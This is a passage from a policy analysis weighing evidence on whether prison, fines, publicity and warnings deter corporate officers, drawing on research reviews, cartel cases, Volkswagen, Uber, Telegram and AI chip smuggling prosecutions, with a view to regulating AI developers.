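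The hybrid approach has gaps. A company can stay silent about a serious incident if nobody asks about it, so the law also needs a duty to report such incidents and a criminal penalty for deliberately hiding them. And an officer who answers every question truthfully, then releases a catastrophic model, commits no crime unless a regulator has already forbidden the release. A legislature could close that gap by requiring approval before release, so that an unapproved release would count as defying the regulator, or by creating a separate offence of knowingly exposing the public to grave danger.

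## What is known about prison as a deterrent for officers

Most officers probably fear prison more than a fine on their company. Researchers have had little chance to test whether that fear makes them obey the law, because courts imprison few executives and no country exposes a random group of them to the risk.

### Reviews of corporate crime research

The broadest review is *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014). They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other legal measures against corporate crime. Their broad definition of corporate crime includes price-fixing, pollution and late paperwork. Many of the studies left out the figures needed to calculate an effect, and most of the review's averages come from fewer than ten studies.

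The table gives the main results from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 0.02 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
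| Same, comparing two groups | 8 | 0.87 standard deviations | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures combined | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.08 means that differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending. For individuals, the average effect of punitive sanctions was smaller, at about 0.03, and could easily be zero.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of prison. Simpson and colleagues counted fines, prosecutions, guilty verdicts and jail terms together as punitive sanctions, so weak effects of fines could hide a strong deterrent effect of prison, or the other way round. For financial offences, punitive sanctions were associated with less offending by companies but more offending by individuals. They read this as a hint that sanctions on companies work better for such crimes. The evidence is tentative because the result for individuals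 didn't hold up in a second group of studies.

Eight studies of inspections that compared two groups found a large deterrent effect, while 18 that used correlations found none. One possible reason for the difference is that regulators inspect and punish the worst companies most, so data from a single point in time would show heavy enforcement alongside heavy offending even if enforcement works. The review's summary says no company-level effect of regulatory policy was significant, which doesn't match its own results.

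Poor research methods also seem to have inflated some of the effects. Studies that lacked an experimental design or statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, as did older studies.

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues later combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

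That last result may not support an enforcement ladder, although Schell-Busey and colleagues compare it to responsive regulation. The 2014 review could count a study as "combined" just because the study added together people's answers about the likelihood of prosecution and the likelihood of inspection. Such a study doesn't test whether a warning followed by a fine works better than a fine alone.

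Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the number of useful studies that Schell-Busey and colleagues had found for their research review, but accepted that the studies were too limited for most of the tests. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews for policymakers, has "low" confidence in this one. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out plans to update it.

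### What companies say about cartels

Cartels are the best case for studying the effect of prison, because the US has for decades jailed executives for fixing prices. Like some breaches of digital rules, cartels are also secret, profitable and planned by a few people.

In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, published a Deloitte survey of 202 companies and 234 competition lawyers, as The Lawyer reported. Both groups ranked criminal penalties as the most important of five sanctions. Companies put fines fourth, below bans on serving as a director and bad publicity. A later survey for the same authority, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), covered more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones. It also singled out reputational damage and criminal sanctions.

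When companies gave the 2007 answers, the UK cartel offence had been in force for four years and no court had convicted anyone of it. The respondents therefore can't have been reporting on how the offence worked in practice, though some may have been thinking of American prisons.

There are other reasons not to treat these rankings as evidence of compliance. A person asked to rank sanctions is likely to imagine each one happening, but a manager deciding whether to join a cartel also considers the odds of getting caught. Managers who are fixing prices are unlikely to describe their reasoning to a pollster. A ranking also only compares sanctions with each other, so prison could come first even if none of the five had much effect.

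Estimates of how many cartels enforcement prevents have similar problems. London Economics estimated that enforcement prevented 28 cartels for every cartel case the authority brought. In the 2007 survey, the companies' answers had implied about 16 and the lawyers' about five. These figures also cover the effect of enforcement as a whole, including fines and publicity, rather than prison alone. The authority had an interest in a high number because it was under pressure to justify its budget.

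### What happened when prison terms rose

In the 1990s, 37% of the individuals sentenced in US federal cartel cases went to prison, for an average of eight months. In the following decade, 62% did, for an average of 20 months. Congress raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten in 2004.

Longer prison sentences don't seem to have ended large cartels. The Justice Department's investigation of car parts suppliers, which became public around 2010, uncovered dozens of conspiracies, many of which had continued throughout the decade in which sentences rose. Longer sentences may still have deterred some executives, but nobody can count the cartels that were never formed.

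US prosecutors have described international cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the American market because their members feared prison. If true, this is better evidence than a survey, since the same people behaved differently depending on whether they risked jail. But the prosecutors were arguing for prison, and they didn't publish a count of such cartels.

In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1981), which measured prices instead of opinions, Block, Nold and Sidak found that bread makers lowered their mark-ups after the government brought price-fixing cases. They attributed most of the effect to the threat of large damages claims by customers, because the criminal penalties at the time were small. The study therefore provides evidence that enforcement in general deters price-fixing, but little evidence about the effect of long prison terms.

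The UK's experience mostly shows that a criminal offence can be hard to use. Its cartel law allowed up to five years in prison, but prosecutors initially had to prove that the accused had acted dishonestly. The first three people convicted, in 2008, pleaded guilty to their part in a cartel for marine hoses, which carry oil between ships and storage facilities. They had made a deal with American prosecutors that let them serve their time at home. In 2010 the trial of four current and former British Airways executives collapsed after a large batch of emails came to light late. In 2015 a jury acquitted two men accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, even though a third had pleaded guilty.

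Parliament removed the dishonesty requirement in 2014, but only for agreements made after that. By the end of 2017, five people had been convicted of the offence, all after pleading guilty, and only three had gone to prison. An executive who ranked criminal penalties first in 2007 could reasonably have ranked them lower by then.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The scandal, which broke in September 2015, is probably the closest precedent for jailing people over what a company's code did.

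| Person | Court and year | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | US, 2017 | 3 years 4 months |
| Oliver Schmidt, manager of a US environmental office | US, 2017 | 7 years |
| Rupert Stadler, former chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen brand | Germany, 2023 | 1 year 9 months, suspended |
| Former head of diesel engine development | Germany, 2025 | 4 years 6 months |
| Former head of drive electronics | Germany, 2025 | 2 years 7 months |

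In the American cases, courts punished deception of regulators and customers. In May 2025, the German court sentenced the last two managers for fraud against car buyers and gave two of their colleagues suspended sentences. Prosecutors could point to a specification that the company had certified and to code written to evade it, so none of these courts had to decide how safe or clean a car should be.

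The sentences support some of the objections to prison. The German verdicts came almost ten years after the scandal. Schmidt got the longest sentence, but he wasn't near the top of the company. The FBI could arrest him only because he had gone to Florida on holiday. US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the US. His German trial began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks, after he had an accident.

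New diesel cars did become cleaner on the road, but it is impossible to say how much the prison terms contributed, because other pressures arose around the same time. The EU began testing new models on real roads in September 2017, a week after Liang's sentencing, so manufacturers could no longer rely on software that recognised laboratory tests. Volkswagen had also paid tens of billions of euros in fines, compensation and repairs.

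### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had recently testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an earlier breach. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber didn't tell the commission about the breach until a new chief executive took over.

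In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, although prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not having weak security, so the case is an example of criminal liability reserved for people who deceive a regulator.

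The judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case should expect to go to prison. Security chiefs noticed, and in a 2023 survey by the security company Proofpoint, 62% of them said they were worried about personal liability. The survey again measures stated fear, not whether they report more breaches or just buy better insurance. Comparing how quickly companies disclosed breaches before and after the verdict would be more useful, but the results would be hard to interpret because new disclosure rules for listed companies took effect in the US in 2023.

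### Telegram and X in France

The clearest change in behaviour came after an arrest, before any conviction. In August 2024 French police detained Pavel Durov, founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris. Judges placed him under formal investigation for offences including refusing to give information to the authorities and complicity in running a platform that enabled organised crime. The complicity offence carries up to ten years in prison. He had to post €5 million in bail and stay in France.

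The following month, Telegram changed its policy to say it would give the phone numbers and internet addresses of criminal suspects to authorities with valid legal requests. It reported answering 14 US requests in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the whole year.

That enormous increase is in conduct, not opinion. Some of it may have come from police forces that had previously thought it pointless to ask. Durov also said that Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018. Still, given the timing, his arrest probably mattered. The case also suggests that detention and a travel ban can put heavy pressure on a founder who controls a company, whether or not he stands trial. A government could use the same pressure to obtain data it shouldn't have.

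The judges let Durov travel again in March 2025 and lifted the remaining restrictions that November, with the investigation still open.

The case against X is at an earlier stage. In July 2025 Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into whether X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm, and later added the output of its chatbot, Grok. They searched X's French offices in February 2026 and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. A summons of this kind isn't a criminal charge. X has called the investigation political.

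### Smuggled AI chips

The US has used criminal law against individuals far more readily over AI hardware than over AI software. It restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and people who deliberately break the rules can face up to 20 years in prison. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions.

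Several of the accused run companies. The most prominent is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. He has pleaded not guilty. Another defendant, Benlin Yuan, was the chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Alan Hao Hsu and the Texas company he owned pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

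The person who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, is a contractor, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment describes him as a "fixer" who helped set up dummy servers to show a government inspector after the real ones had gone to China. EconoTimes reports that a recording from the night before the inspection shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors rarely get such vivid evidence of intent, and they would be unlikely to find similar evidence at a developer that had only cut a safety test short.

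Actual sentences may be far below the maximum. Clough (2026) reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal court in California sentenced one defendant to a year and a day.

Nobody has measured whether these cases reduce smuggling. The Super Micro case isn't encouraging, because earlier arrests didn't deter Sun. Federal agents arrested two people in Los Angeles in August 2025 and four more in November, as described in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and the inspection took place that December. But someone who has already helped smuggle servers has a strong reason to keep covering it up, so the arrests may have done more to discourage people who hadn't started.

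Super Micro isn't a defendant, and it told reporters that the case hadn't affected its operations. GDPR enforcement is almost the reverse, since regulators fine companies and usually leave their managers alone.

### No known prosecutions under the Online Safety Act

No senior manager is known to have been prosecuted under the UK's Online Safety Act. In his October 2026 letter to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths discusses fines, debts and court orders but doesn't mention a criminal case. A prosecution could be under way without publicity. But Ofcom has generally responded to unanswered information requests with fines, and a fine rules out prosecution for the same failure.

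The Act's criminal offences may still influence managers who have never seen anyone prosecuted. The UK cartel offence suggests that managers do fear prosecution at first, but that companies could eventually learn how small the risk is.

### Publicity as a cheaper deterrent

Publicity costs much less than a trial, and the evidence for it is much better. The best evidence is Johnson's comparison of US workplace safety fines just above and just below $40,000, the cutoff for a press release, which the agency sent to local media and trade publications.

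JLC's *Study*, an article in a construction trade magazine, reports that compliance at other workplaces improved by 73% after a press release and that injuries also fell. The estimate that one release has the same effect as 210 inspections is less direct. Johnson said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that he had to make some assumptions to reach it, and his calculation draws on about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. A regulator overseeing companies spread around the world shouldn't expect the same ratio.

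Johnson thinks employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who might quit or demand higher pay if they learned the job was dangerous. He told the American Economic Association that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective, though social media might fill part of the gap. Large AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so publicity about skipped safety tests could hurt them in a similar way. Such publicity would probably have little effect on companies as defiant as 4chan or Clearview AI.

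The deterrent effect of prison is also hard to separate from that of publicity. Prosecuting an executive attracts more attention than a press release, and Simpson and colleagues suggest that the damage to reputation may deter people more than the prosecution itself. If so, a regulator could get some of the same deterrent effect by naming the officers responsible for a breach when it announces a fine. It would have to be sure of its facts, because the people it names would not have a trial in which to clear themselves.

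### Sanctions ranked by evidence

The order below reflects how convincingly researchers have shown that a sanction changes conduct, whatever its severity.

| Rank | Sanction | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning or reminder | Randomised trials with website owners and taxpayers |
| 2 | Publicity about a fine | Workplaces on either side of the $40,000 cutoff |
| 3 | Fine | Pollution records from US paper mills |
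| 4 | Exclusion from the market | UK cases in which sites complied under threat, with no comparison group |
| 5 | Arrest or prison | Surveys about cartels, and individual cases such as Telegram |
| 6 | Ban on running companies | Surveys only |

Ranking penalties by the strength of the evidence for them nearly inverts the enforcement pyramid, putting warnings at the top and prison at the bottom. Regulators send thousands of letters and jail hardly anyone, which gives the pyramid its shape and partly explains the ranking, since it produces plenty of data on letters. Prison ranks low because its effect is unknown, and that effect could be large. Warnings rank high mainly for corrections that cost little, and no experiment has shown that a letter would stop a developer from releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

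The UK could produce better evidence on criminal liability fairly soon. Disobeying Ofcom's final decisions is a crime for some duties, such as certain child protection rules and now the removal of intimate images, but not for others. Ofcom could publish how often and how quickly companies obey each kind of order. Companies may take child protection more seriously anyway, which would distort the comparison. The intimate-image duties could help Ofcom reduce this problem by letting it compare how the same companies respond to orders with and without a criminal penalty.
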